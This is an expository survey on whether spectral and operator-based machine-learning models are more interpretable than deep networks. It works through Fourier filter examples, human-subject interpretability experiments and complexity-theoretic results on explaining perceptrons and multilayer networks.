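# Interpretability of Operator-Based and Spectral Models Compared with Deep Networks

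## What are operator-based and spectral models, and why are they called interpretable?

Operator-based and spectral models are machine-learning methods that treat data as functions or signals, break them into standard components such as waves of different frequencies, and learn how strongly to pass, damp or combine those components. Most of the mathematics predates machine learning and comes from signal processing and functional analysis, the study of spaces of functions. Interest in these methods comes partly from dissatisfaction with deep neural networks, which perform well on many tasks but whose inner workings are hard to explain. Advocates of the spectral approach argue that their models largely avoid this problem because the numbers in them correspond to things people already understand. *Operator-Based Machine Intelligence* (Kiruluta, Lemos and Burity, 2025) makes this argument for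 the whole family of models, so its version is the one to test.

### Functions, bases and operators

A function can behave much like a vector. A sound recording is a function of time, and sampling it at n moments gives a list of n numbers. The inner product of two such lists is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. For continuous functions, an integral replaces the sum. The inner product of a vector with itself is its squared length, and two vectors are orthogonal, which generalizes being at right angles, when their inner product is zero. A Hilbert space is a vector space with an inner product that is also complete, meaning that any sequence whose elements eventually get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space.

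A basis is a set of elements in which every element of the space has exactly one expansion, that is, one way of writing it as a weighted sum. The weights are the coefficients. If the basis elements φₙ are orthogonal and have length one, a single inner product gives each coefficient:

f = Σₙ ⟨f, φₙ⟩ φₙ

The squares of the coefficients then add up to the squared length of f, so the coefficients account for the whole signal without overlap. A space has many bases. Miller (2019) stresses in *An introduction to functional analysis for science and engineering* that changing the basis changes only the column of coefficients, not the function.

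An operator maps functions to functions. It is linear if it preserves sums and scaling, and on finite lists of numbers a linear operator is a matrix. An eigenvector, or eigenfunction, is a nonzero input that the operator only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The spectrum is the set of eigenvalues, together with any continuous part in infinite dimensions. A continuous part can arise with signals on an endless time line. An operator may multiply every frequency by a definite number, but a sinusoid that never stops has infinite norm, so it lies outside the Hilbert space and cannot be an eigenfunction there.

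Infinite dimensions cause other difficulties, and compactness removes many of them. A compact operator is a linear operator that can be approximated as closely as one likes by finite-rank operators, whose outputs span only finitely many dimensions. Miller illustrates the need for compactness with an orthonormal basis of an infinite-dimensional space. Any two basis vectors lie √2 apart, so no subsequence of them converges, but a compact operator maps them to a sequence that has a convergent subsequence. *Sketching Outside the Hilbert Space for the Infinite-Dimensional Randomised SVD* (Lynch-Davies and Webb, 2026) states that a compact operator that is also self-adjoint, meaning that ⟨x, Ay⟩ = ⟨Ax, y⟩, can be fully described by orthogonal eigenvectors with real eigenvalues, which can accumulate only at zero. An operator can have this kind of description without being compact. The identity operator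 in infinite dimensions is already diagonal, but it is not compact because all its eigenvalues equal 1.

Many useful operators are not self-adjoint, and some map one space to a different one, where eigenvectors make no sense. Singular values take over that role. *Elements of resolvent methods in fluid mechanics* (2019) gives the form for a compact operator T:

Tx = Σᵢ σᵢ ⟨x, φᵢ⟩ ψᵢ

The inner product gives the amount of φᵢ in the input, the singular value σᵢ scales that amount, and ψᵢ is the component that appears in the output. The singular values of a compact operator shrink to zero if there are infinitely many of them, so a finite number of terms can approximate the operator.

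### A filter worked by hand

A filter rescales each frequency of a signal by its own factor, so its matrix is diagonal in the Fourier basis, whose elements are sinusoids.

Let s = (1, 0, −1, 0) be a slow wave that completes one cycle in four samples, and f = (1, −1, 1, −1) a fast wave that completes two. We can combine them into the signal x = 3s + 2f = (5, −2, −1, −2). The two waves, the constant (1, 1, 1, 1) and the delayed slow wave (0, 1, 0, −1) form an orthogonal basis for signals of this length. The coefficient of each basis vector is its inner product with x divided by its squared length. This gives 6/2 = 3 for the slow wave, 8/4 = 2 for the fast wave and zero for the other two, which are the amounts we used to build x.

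Now apply a filter that halves the fast wave and leaves everything else alone. On the coefficients there is almost nothing to do: 3 stays 3, 2 becomes 1, and the output is 3s + f = (4, −1, −2, −1). On the samples, the same filter is this matrix:

```
          7   1  -1   1
  1/8  ×  1   7   1  -1
         -1   1   7   1
          1  -1   1   7
```

Multiplying it by x gives the same output. The first entry, for instance, is (35 − 2 + 1 − 2)/8 = 4.

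Each row of the matrix is the row above it shifted one place with wraparound, which makes the matrix circulant. Multiplying by a circulant matrix is convolution, meaning that every output sample is a weighted sum of input samples, with the same pattern of weights at every position. *Discovering Transforms* (Bamieh, 2018) shows that a matrix is circulant exactly when it commutes with shifts, so that delaying a signal and then filtering it gives the same result as filtering it and then delaying it. The paper derives the Fourier basis from this property alone. All circulant matrices of a given size share the same eigenvectors, which are sampled complex sinusoids, and each matrix's eigenvalues are the discrete Fourier transform (DFT) of its first column. Here the first column is (7, 1, −1, 1)/8 and its DFT is (1, 1, ½, 1), where ½ is the eigenvalue for the fast wave.

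Both descriptions are complete and correct. Each matrix entry also has a meaning. For example, the 1/8 just below the diagonal means that each output sample includes an eighth of the previous input sample. But few people would see from the sixteen nonzero entries that the operator halves one wave and leaves the others unchanged. This is easier to see in the Fourier basis because that basis makes the filter diagonal, as it does any linear operator that acts the same way at every moment. A linear operator without that symmetry is generally still a full matrix in the Fourier basis.

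The spectrum also shows properties that are hard to see in the samples, such as whether a filter can be inverted. *Foundations of Polar Linear Algebra* (Guasti, 2026) gives the example of a filter with first column (1, 0, 1, 0), whose DFT is (2, 0, 2, 0). The two zeros mean that the filter destroys two frequencies and has no inverse. For the signal x above, it returns (4, −4, 4, −4). This output contains none of the slow wave, so no later step can use it to recover the fact that x had three parts of that wave.

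### The models, and the networks they are set against

A deep network alternates linear maps with a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Its weights are the entries of the matrices in those maps, and training adjusts them to make the network's errors small. Beyond the first layer, each weight multiplies an output of an earlier layer rather than a measured input or a known wave, and its effect on the final answer depends on the layers that follow.

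What unites the alternatives, in the account of Lakshmanan (2026), in *Learning in Function Spaces*, is that an operator supplies a basis and learning means estimating a function in that basis. The family has five main branches:

- Kernel methods predict by comparing a new input with the training examples, f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ), where the kernel K scores similarity and the learned numbers αᵢ weight the examples.
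- Fourier models expand an input in sinusoids and multiply each coefficient by a factor that the designer fixes or training sets.
- Scattering networks pass a signal through fixed filters made of wavelets (short, localised waves), take absolute values, and average.
- Koopman models follow a changing system through a linear operator that acts on quantities measured from it, even when the system's own rule is nonlinear.
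- Learned spectral dictionaries represent data as combinations of a few waves whose frequencies come out of training.

Operator-based models overlap with deep networks. Lakshmanan also describes convolutional neural networks as stacks of convolution operators. Kiruluta and colleagues include the Fourier neural operator among their examples, and it alternates linear filtering with nonlinear functions just as a deep network does. Each weight matrix in a deep network is a linear operator whose singular values can be computed. Any advantage in interpretability must therefore come from the basis or from having little nonlinearity between operators, rather than from the presence of operators.

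### The claim

Kiruluta and colleagues call interpretability perhaps the most prominent advantage of these models. Their reasoning has four stated steps and one that they leave unstated:

1. The models consist of linear or compact operators, so functional analysis can describe their structure, spectrum and behaviour.
2. Coefficients are "amplitudes of basis components".
3. Filtering is a well-defined change in frequency space.
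4. The weights and activations of deep networks, by contrast, "rarely lend themselves to physical or semantic interpretation".
5. People can therefore understand a spectral model better than a deep network.

All of this holds for the four-sample filter, but in general the steps are different kinds of claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next. Having a spectrum determines which theorems apply to an operator. If a coefficient is an amplitude, its value is fixed once someone chooses a basis. Whether anyone can use such numbers to explain or predict what a model does is a question about people. For example, a photograph with a million pixels has a million Fourier coefficients, each the amplitude of an exactly specified wave, but nobody can tell by reading them whether the picture shows a cat.

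The opening step is also imprecise. The filter from the worked example is not compact when it acts on functions over an interval, which contain infinitely many frequencies. It still halves one wave and leaves the rest unchanged, so infinitely many of its eigenvalues equal 1, whereas a compact filter's factors must approach zero as the frequency rises. The filter is still just as readable, which suggests that its readability does not depend on compactness.

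Guasti (2026) still presents a spectral architecture as "more interpretable" because it splits a problem into separate modes. The results offered as support, on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, are about reliable training, convergence and parameter efficiency.

### What the comparison table measures

Kiruluta and colleagues aimed to compare their models with neural networks on accuracy, data efficiency, interpretability and computational cost. Their six-row summary table is condensed here. BLEU-4, CIDEr and SPICE measure how well machine-generated image captions match those written by people, and BLIP-2 is an established vision-language model.

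| Model | Task | Result | Compared with neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering network | Recognising textures (CUReT) | 98.6% accuracy | Comparable; better with little data |
| Scattering network | Recognising speech sounds (TIMIT) | "Competitive" accuracy | Fewer parameters, more robust to noise |
| Koopman model | Forecasting the Lorenz and Duffing systems | Accurate long-term predictions; "spectral interpretability" | More stable than recurrent networks, better at recovering modes |
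| Koopman model | Analysing invariant subspaces for control | Extracts eigenmodes and invariant structures | Permits control and stability analysis "not possible in RNNs" |
| Spectral dictionary | Captioning images (MS-COCO) | BLEU-4 39.2, CIDEr 127.5, SPICE 27.0 | Closes 85% of the gap to BLIP-2 with 60% fewer parameters |
| Spectral dictionary | Answering questions about images (VQAv2) | "Strong performance", marked as inferred | 2.3 times less peak memory than BLIP-2 |

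Only two of the table's six rows give a numerical score for the task. Interpretability appears as a two-word remark in the results column for Koopman forecasting, and perhaps again in the extraction of eigenmodes. The table does not score interpretability, report any trial in which a person used eigenmodes or coefficients to predict what a model would do, or compare an explanation of a spectral model with one of a neural network. The accuracy and memory figures support a different conclusion, that some of these models are competitive and use little memory.

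The spectral-dictionary rows cover the largest and most modern system in the table, which comes from Kiruluta and Burity's *From Pixels and Words to Waves* (2025). It is a deep network with 24 layers, 1.1 billion parameters and a nonlinear block in every layer. Unlike a transformer, it uses learned waves, called atoms, instead of attention to mix information across positions in the input. The evidence for its transparency is a set of pictures showing the frequency content of four atoms, out of 128 in each spectral block, with a commentary on each. Kiruluta and Burity write that one low-frequency atom dominates when a caption describes a whole scene, such as a sunset sky, and that a diagonal one responds to surfboards and ski poles. These are reasonable hypotheses, but they do not report how often the associations hold. They test the effect of using fewer atoms overall, but do not remove the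 surfboard atom to see whether captions about surfboards get worse.

### The limits that its proponents concede

Kiruluta and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. The number of basis functions can become unmanageable for video or three-dimensional data. Most spectral transformations are also linear, while most interesting problems are not, so designers add thresholds, absolute values or ordinary neural layers, which the researchers accept can reduce the model's analytic clarity. For example, a learnable filter from the same paper multiplies a coefficient of size c by c/(c + θ), where training sets θ. With θ = 2, a wave of amplitude 2 shrinks by half, but a wave of amplitude 4 shrinks by only a third. The rule is still readable, but the filter no longer has a single factor for each frequency, so a list of eigenvalues can't describe it as it did the earlier filter.

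Their most important concession is that performance is highly sensitive to how well the basis fits the data, and that the traditional choices fit poorly when features are localised or change over time. The simplest example is a click, a single event at one moment, which in the four-sample space is the signal (1, 0, 0, 0). Its expansion is a quarter of the constant, half of the slow wave and a quarter of the fast wave. Each of those numbers is the amplitude of a known component, but together they make the click harder to recognise than the raw samples did.

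Kiruluta and colleagues treat this mainly as a performance problem and propose learning the basis from data. They suggest several tools, including variational autoencoders, which are neural networks that compress and reconstruct data. Learning the basis may well improve accuracy, but it weakens the argument for interpretability, because the coefficients in the worked example were informative only to someone who already knew what a sinusoid is. A reader can interpret the coefficient of a learned function only as far as they understand that function, and if a neural network produced it, understanding it may require interpreting the network.

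## What should count as interpretable, and how has it been tested on people?

The comparison by Kiruluta and colleagues lacks an interpretability score, and anyone adding one must first decide what it should measure. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, examined the popular claim that linear models are preferable to deep networks because they are interpretable, and found that many papers made such claims without defining interpretability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability an ill-defined concept and sorts models by the categories Lipton proposed.

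### Transparency of the whole, the parts and the training

Lipton distinguishes three things people may mean when they call a model transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, carry out every calculation that leads to the prediction. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when a node in a decision tree stands for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". It is algorithmically transparent if we understand its learning procedure well enough to prove, for example, that it converges to a unique solution.

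Linear models clearly do better than deep networks on algorithmic transparency. Lipton argues that whether they also do better on simulatability and decomposability depends on the model's size and inputs. People may disagree about how long a simulation can reasonably take, but human capacity is so limited that their answers can differ by only a few orders of magnitude. A linear model with enough inputs can therefore be harder to simulate than a compact neural network. Decomposability fails when the inputs mean nothing to the reader. To match a deep network's accuracy, linear models often need heavily engineered inputs, while deep networks tend to work on raw or lightly processed data, so a designer who switches to a linear model may gain algorithmic transparency but lose decomposability. Even a weight on a familiar input can mislead. In Lipton's example, the association between flu vaccination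 and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

All of this applies to spectral models. A Fourier or wavelet coefficient is an engineered input, though it has an exact definition. The operator theorems that Kiruluta and colleagues appeal to offer something close to algorithmic transparency, but they don't make a model simulatable or decomposable.

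### Measuring it

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as the ability to explain something or present it in understandable terms to a human. Under that definition, whether a model is interpretable is an experimental question, and they describe three levels of evidence for answering it.

- Application-grounded evaluation has real users do their real work with the model, such as doctors making diagnoses.
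- Human-grounded evaluation gives people, often without special training, a simplified task. In forward simulation they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation they also see the output, and say what would have to change to produce a different one.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers measure a proxy, such as how few inputs the model uses.

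Proxies are easy to use, but Doshi-Velez and Kim think they are most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of model or the proxy. The argument for spectral models treats being made of known components as a proxy for interpretability, and this proxy has not been validated in that way.

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so some researchers now use language models for the forward simulation instead. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these simulators can predict outputs without using the explanations. If a language model can guess the output from the input alone, it will score well however poor the explanation is.

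### Interpretable from the start, or explained afterwards

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use inherently interpretable models in areas such as criminal justice and healthcare, because explaining a black box after the fact is likely to perpetuate bad practice and may do serious harm. Rudin uses "explanation" to mean an understanding of how a model works, not how the world works. Designers of spectral models could appeal to this argument only after showing that their models are interpretable.

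*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares a black box with an additive model, which sums one curve per input, and with simple predictors rebuilt from explanations of the black box. It scores them by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The black box scored 0.917, the additive model 0.900, and a predictor rebuilt from SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the inputs, 0.895. The paper concludes that a black box with explanations does well, since users keep the accuracy and lose little of what the interpretable model would have shown them. But the results also give Rudin some support. The additive model does slightly better than the rebuilt predictor and can be read without an approximation, while the explanations omit whatever makes the black box more accurate. The rebuilt predictors are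 also additive, so they can't convey interactions between inputs. Nobody had to use the explanations, so the study measures only how much information they contain.

*findr* (2026) describes a credit-risk model that adds a neural network to a logistic regression, a linear model whose output is a probability. The coefficients of the linear part remain readable. They are nearly enough to explain the decisions on datasets where the relationship is roughly linear, but on two others, Taiwan and GMSC, a reader also has to examine the network. Similarly, the readable part of a spectral model with ordinary neural layers may account for most of the model's behaviour or very little of it.

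In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) goes further and challenges the widespread agreement that machine learning has a black box problem. Krishnan argues that "interpretability" and related terms lack precise meanings when applied to algorithms, which makes them hard to use in solving the problems that led people to ask for interpretability. If so, an overall interpretability score would be of little use. Narrower questions that have answers would be more useful, and the experiments give some idea of which ones to ask.

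### The apartment experiments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model. The model used either two inputs or eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or only its prediction. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. Apart from one unusual apartment, the models' rounded predictions were also the same, so any differences in behaviour came from the presentation. The two-input model was:

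price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw this formula predicted the model's output better than any other group. Those who saw all eight coefficients did worst, even compared with people who saw no coefficients, although eight inputs is very few for a machine learning model.

Participants with the clear two-input model could simulate it, but they followed its predictions no more closely than participants with the eight-input black box. On ordinary apartments, they would have been more accurate on average if they had adopted the model's predictions unchanged.

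The researchers also included apartments on which the model was badly wrong. One had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model's estimate was $1,516,000, compared with $816,000 for the same apartment with one bathroom. People who could see the coefficients were less likely to correct this overestimate than people who couldn't. The researchers got the same results in a second experiment with 750 new participants, in which they divided the prices by ten to bring them closer to prices in the rest of the country.

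Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload: people busy with the coefficients overlooked the odd apartment. In a third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of seeing coefficients disappeared. In the fourth, with 800 people, half saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing coefficients again made people worse at correcting the model when there was no message, but it made no significant difference when there was one. This fits the overload explanation well and suggests that people did worse because they neglected the apartment, not because they knew the formula.

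The coefficients distracted laypeople who were estimating prices, but they helped the researchers find the model's mistakes. The researchers designed the unusual apartments after noticing that $350,000 per bathroom would produce absurd prices, and they write that this kind of analysis would have been harder with a black box.

These experiments can't settle whether linear models are easier to understand than deep ones, because the black box was itself a linear model with its coefficients hidden. They also cover only one task. Using a different task, *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found that the number of inputs had no detectable effect on people's ability to tell which of two black boxes was more accurate. However, the study's simplest explanation method, ridge regression (a linear regression that penalises large weights), worked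 best.

The form of a description can matter even when its content stays the same. Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman, in *What do we even know about interpretability?*, showed people the same model as either a logical formula or a points score. People relied more on the points score and made more serious errors with it. When the researchers replaced the score's whole-number coefficients with fractions, people behaved similarly to how they did with the formula. People could also respond differently to the four-sample filter depending on whether they see its matrix or its eigenvalues.

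### Experiments with explained networks

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) used a real but small neural network with six inputs to classify either wines or mushrooms. They approximated it with a linear model or a decision tree and chose cases so that the approximation agreed with the network 90% of the time. They analyzed data from 340 people after excluding 300 others who failed a comprehension check.

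People who could see the tree predicted the network's output correctly for 78.7% of mushrooms, compared with 65.6% for people who could see the linear weights. On wine quality, where the relationships are closer to linear, people working from memory were correct 72.3% of the time with the weights and 63.9% with the tree. Guessing would give 50%. Counterfactual simulation, which required people to change one property of a wine so that the network would reverse its classification, was harder. People succeeded 43.6% of the time after learning the weights and 26.8% after learning the tree.

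Participants who followed the explanation exactly would have scored 90% on the forward task. Most of the errors therefore came from how people applied the explanation, even though there were only six inputs and the participants had passed a test. The results also do not show whether weights or rules are better in general, because the better description depended on the data.

Explanations can help people predict much larger systems. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* reports on CW-Net, which explains the behaviour of a deep network that drives a car. In replays of surprising situations from a private track, the explanations consistently improved both experts' and non-experts' predictions of what the car would do. On public roads, they improved awareness of the situation when something surprising happened and did no harm otherwise. People could predict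 the network's behaviour without understanding its individual weights.

Explanations have added little to the benefit people get from a model's advice. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, ten clinicians estimated foetal age from 65 ultrasound images in each of three stages. Their average error was 23.5 days unaided and 15.7 days with a model's predictions. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further reduction was not statistically significant. With only ten participants, a modest benefit could easily go undetected, but Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, found much the same pattern across 27 articles. People given AI advice with explanations did better than people given no advice (4,589 participants), but only slightly better than people given the same kind of advice without explanations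 (7,706 participants). Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, and the type of explanation made no significant difference.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues gave 200 people AI advice on a pricing task, with explanations for some of them. The explanations made the system seem more transparent. Perceived transparency was directly linked to people less often abandoning a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. But it was also linked to more trust in the AI and a tendency to hold it responsible, which were in turn linked to people making this mistake more often. The study randomized only the explanations, so the evidence for the roles of trust and responsibility is correlational.

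Interpretable models can also lead people to reject good advice. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) studied employees of a fashion company who decided how many products to send to each store. When uncertainty seemed high, employees accepted more recommendations from an uninterpretable model than from an interpretable one of similar quality, and they performed better. Interviews suggested that some had overruled the interpretable model because they overestimated how well they understood it.

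None of these experiments tested people on a Fourier, scattering or Koopman model, so they do not directly support the conclusion that people understand spectral models better than deep networks. They do show that predicting a model's output, finding its faults and making good decisions with it are different abilities, and that a way of presenting a model can improve one and harm another.

### Five tests

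A claim about interpretability is easier to check if it specifies what a reader can do or conclude, as the five tests below do. A "reading" is any statement that someone bases on part of a model, such as "each bathroom adds $350,000".

1. Can a person simulate the model? Given an input, they should be able to work out the output, or at least predict how it will change when the input does.
2. Can we answer questions about the model cheaply? The reader may use a computer here. Typical questions are which inputs were enough to settle a decision and what is the smallest change that would reverse it, and complexity theory has theorems on what the answers cost.
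3. Does the reading hold of the data as well as of the model? This is Rudin's distinction between how a model works and how the world works. The apartment model really does add $350,000 for a third bathroom, but buyers of one-bedroom apartments do not.
4. Is the quantity identifiable? Independent estimates should converge to the same value. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, similarly require interpretations to be reproducible. A number can pass this test without being legible, as some quantities in transformers do.
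5. Does the reading predict what happens when someone changes the model? Lee and colleagues also want interpretations to be falsifiable and predictive, and changing the model gives a wrong reading a chance to fail. Removing the surfboard atom from Kiruluta and Burity's captioning model would be a test of this kind.

### A linear model with 5,000 inputs

Suppose a lender scores applicants with a linear model that has 5,000 yes-or-no inputs. Each "yes" adds that input's weight to the score, and the lender approves anyone whose score is above zero.

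Nobody could simulate this model in practice, because scoring one applicant by hand could take almost seven hours at five seconds per addition. But a computer can answer many questions about it almost instantly. To find the fewest answers that would have to be reversed to turn a rejection into an approval, it calculates how much reversing each answer would raise the score, then adds these amounts to the score, largest first, until it passes zero. This always gives the right result because the effect of one answer doesn't depend on the others. The same procedure can fail in a model with interactions.

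Answers that are easy to get from the model may still be wrong about the borrowers. A weight describes what an input adds to the prediction when the other 4,999 stay fixed, which can differ, even in sign, from how that input relates to repayment. Even the eight-input apartment model had this problem. Its weight for the total number of rooms was negative to account for the overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues thought some participants might have mistaken this for an error.

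With so many inputs, some will probably be redundant, and then the weights are not identifiable from the data. Suppose everyone in the training data who owns a car also has car insurance, and nobody else does. Weights of 3 for ownership and 0 for insurance give each person the same score as weights of 0 and 3, or 10 and −7, so the data determine only the sum of the weights. Ridge regression would always split that sum equally. This gives training a unique solution, as algorithmic transparency requires, but the equal split comes from the penalty and is not evidence about cars or insurance.

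The weights predict the effects of some changes to the model but not others. In the version trained without a penalty, ownership has a weight of 3 and insurance has a weight of 0. If the lender sets the ownership weight to zero by hand, every car owner's score falls by exactly 3, as the weights suggest. If the lender instead deletes the ownership input and retrains the model, insurance can take over the weight of 3, leaving every score in the training data unchanged. Someone who had concluded from the original weights that ownership mattered and insurance did not would wrongly expect those scores to change.

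## Is a linear model provably easier to explain than a deep network?

Sorting works on the lender's model because each answer moves the score by a fixed amount, which is not guaranteed in a deep network. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, define interpretability using differences of this kind. They compare how much computation it takes to answer a given question about a model's decisions. If answering it for one class of models falls into a strictly lower complexity class than for another, they call the first class more interpretable with respect to that question. For some questions, they proved the common belief that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks.

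### Three questions about one decision

Barceló and colleagues study models whose inputs are all on or off and whose output is yes or no. The linear model of this type is the perceptron, which adds up the weights of the inputs that are on and outputs yes if the total reaches a threshold. They ask three main questions, which they call explainability queries:

- Minimum change required: what is the smallest number of inputs we must reverse to change the decision?
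- Minimum sufficient reason: what is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the decision if we hold them at their current values, whatever the other inputs do?
- Count completions: if we hold some inputs fixed, how many settings of the others keep the decision?

Suppose a perceptron has weights 4, 3, 2 and 1 and outputs yes when the total is at least 6. With all four inputs on, the total is 10, so the output is yes. The first two inputs are a sufficient reason for this decision because keeping them on guarantees a total of at least 7. No single input is enough, since even the first guarantees only 4. Changing the decision also takes two inputs, because turning off any one leaves at least 6, while turning off the first two leaves 3. For the counting question, if only the first input is held on, the other three have eight possible settings. Six of them bring the total to at least 6, so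 the first input alone keeps the decision in 75% of cases.

Sorting the inputs by importance answers the first two questions for any perceptron. An input's importance is the amount by which reversing it would lower the total, which is its weight if the input is on and minus its weight if it is off. Reversing the most important inputs first undoes a yes with the fewest changes, as with the lender's model. A sufficient reason must guarantee the yes even if every free input with positive importance reverses, so it is best to hold the most important inputs fixed. The same argument works for a no with the signs swapped.

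### Why sorting fails for a network

One hidden layer is enough to break this method. Consider a building where a central junction has corridors to junctions A, B and C, and each of those has one more corridor leading to a dead end. That makes seven junctions, counting the dead ends, and six corridors. A guard at a junction can watch every corridor that meets there. A small multilayer perceptron (MLP) has one input per junction, which is on if a guard stands there. For each corridor, between junctions u and v, it has one hidden unit that computes

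max(0, 1 − u − v)

This is 1 if nobody is watching the corridor and 0 otherwise. The network outputs yes if the hidden units add up to zero.

With no guards, the output is no. The smallest number of inputs we must reverse to get a yes is the smallest number of guards that can watch the whole building, which is three, at A, B and C. Ranking the junctions by how many corridors each one covers puts the central junction first, with three. But if we put a guard there, the three outer corridors still need one guard each, which makes four guards, one more than necessary. A central guard's usefulness depends on where the other guards are, so the inputs have no fixed importance to sort by.

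A computer can easily try all 128 placements in this building, but every extra junction doubles the number. The general problem is called vertex cover. In their proof, Barceló and colleagues turn any vertex cover problem into an MLP, so a fast method of finding the fewest changes for every MLP would also solve every vertex cover problem quickly.

### The results

In complexity theory, the class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A Sudoku puzzle, for example, may take a long time to solve but only seconds to check (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*). A problem is NP-complete if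 it is in NP and a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP.

For problems in coNP, a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is no, such as a counterexample. Σ₂ᵖ contains both NP and coNP. A typical problem in Σ₂ᵖ is to decide whether some choice works against every possible response, just as a sufficient reason must hold whatever values the other inputs take. #P contains counting problems, which researchers believe are even harder.

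The comparisons below assume that these classes differ. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody had proved it as of late November 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had just proved an algebraic analogue.

Barceló and colleagues compare perceptrons and MLPs with free binary decision diagrams, a generalisation of decision trees in which branches can merge but no path tests the same input feature twice.

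| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes that reverse the decision | P | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is a given set a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Number of completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The first three questions are easier to answer for perceptrons than for MLPs. Counting is equally hard for both in the general case, but it is easier for perceptrons whose weights are small whole numbers. A computer can then go through the inputs one at a time and keep a tally of how many settings reach each total. With 5,000 inputs and whole-number weights from 1 to 100, it tracks at most 500,001 totals, compared with 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ settings. Weights with many digits can make nearly every total different, in which case the tally saves no work. Barceló and colleagues show that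 a fast algorithm can still approximate the count for any perceptron. For MLPs, counting remains hard even when the weights are small or an approximate count is enough.

The table doesn't support a simple ranking of models from readable to unreadable. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for ordinary decision trees, which many people consider the easiest models to read. These classes also don't separate shallow networks from deep ones, because the hardness results already hold for networks with a few layers. Barceló and colleagues needed a finer theory to find a difference. Under a further assumption and with a limit on the number of digits in each weight, they prove that finding the fewest changes is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

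### Questions about the whole model

All of these questions are local, meaning each concerns a single decision. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, study global versions, which concern the model's behaviour on every input. A global sufficient reason is a set of features whose values, whatever they are, determine the decision. The smallest such set contains exactly the features that can ever change the decision, so each model has only one smallest set.

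A smallest local sufficient reason for a perceptron's decision is easy to compute, but it may not be unique. Suppose a perceptron has a threshold of 10 and twenty inputs, each with weight 1, and that every input is on. Any ten inputs form a smallest sufficient reason, so the same decision has 184,756 equally good explanations. Two people could receive correct explanations with no inputs in common.

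Global sufficient reasons are unique, but Bassan and colleagues prove that finding one for a perceptron is coNP-complete, although the local version of the problem is in P. An input with a nonzero weight may never affect a perceptron's output. With weights of 4, 2, 2 and 1 and a threshold of 6, for example, the last input could change the decision only if the others added up to exactly 5, but their sum is always even. If the first weight were 3 instead of 4, the last input would matter, because 3 and 2 make 5.

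To tell whether an input matters, we may therefore have to check whether some of the other weights add up to a particular target. This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete, and Bassan and colleagues use it in their proof. As with counting, the difficulty comes from weights with many digits. If the weights were small whole numbers, we could solve the problem by keeping a tally of possible totals.

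Finding the smallest global sufficient reason is coNP-complete for both perceptrons and MLPs, so perceptrons lose their advantage here. For MLPs, the global version is easier than the local one, which is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Perceptrons still do better on some global questions. For example, checking whether reversing a particular input always reverses the model's decision takes polynomial time for a perceptron but is coNP-complete for an MLP.

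### Explanations that stay realistic

A sufficient reason has to hold for every setting of the other inputs, including settings that never occur. A list of the fewest changes that would reverse a decision can also produce unrealistic inputs. For example, it might change one of the lender's applicants' answer about car insurance but not the one about owning a car, so the model would be scoring a kind of person who never appeared in its training data.

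*Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) analyses explanations that may consider only inputs a second classifier marks as realistic. If the second classifier is an MLP, explaining a perceptron becomes as hard as explaining an MLP. Finding the fewest changes that alter the prediction is then NP-complete, and finding the smallest sufficient reason is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

Finding the fewest changes that reverse a perceptron's decision is NP-complete even when the test for realistic inputs is only a second perceptron. To reverse a yes, the total must fall below the model's threshold, but the second perceptron can limit how far it falls. Together, the two conditions can force the changes to add up to one exact number, which again leads to a subset-sum problem. Amir and colleagues show that decision trees avoid this problem, because combining a tree with another that marks realistic inputs produces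 a single tree.

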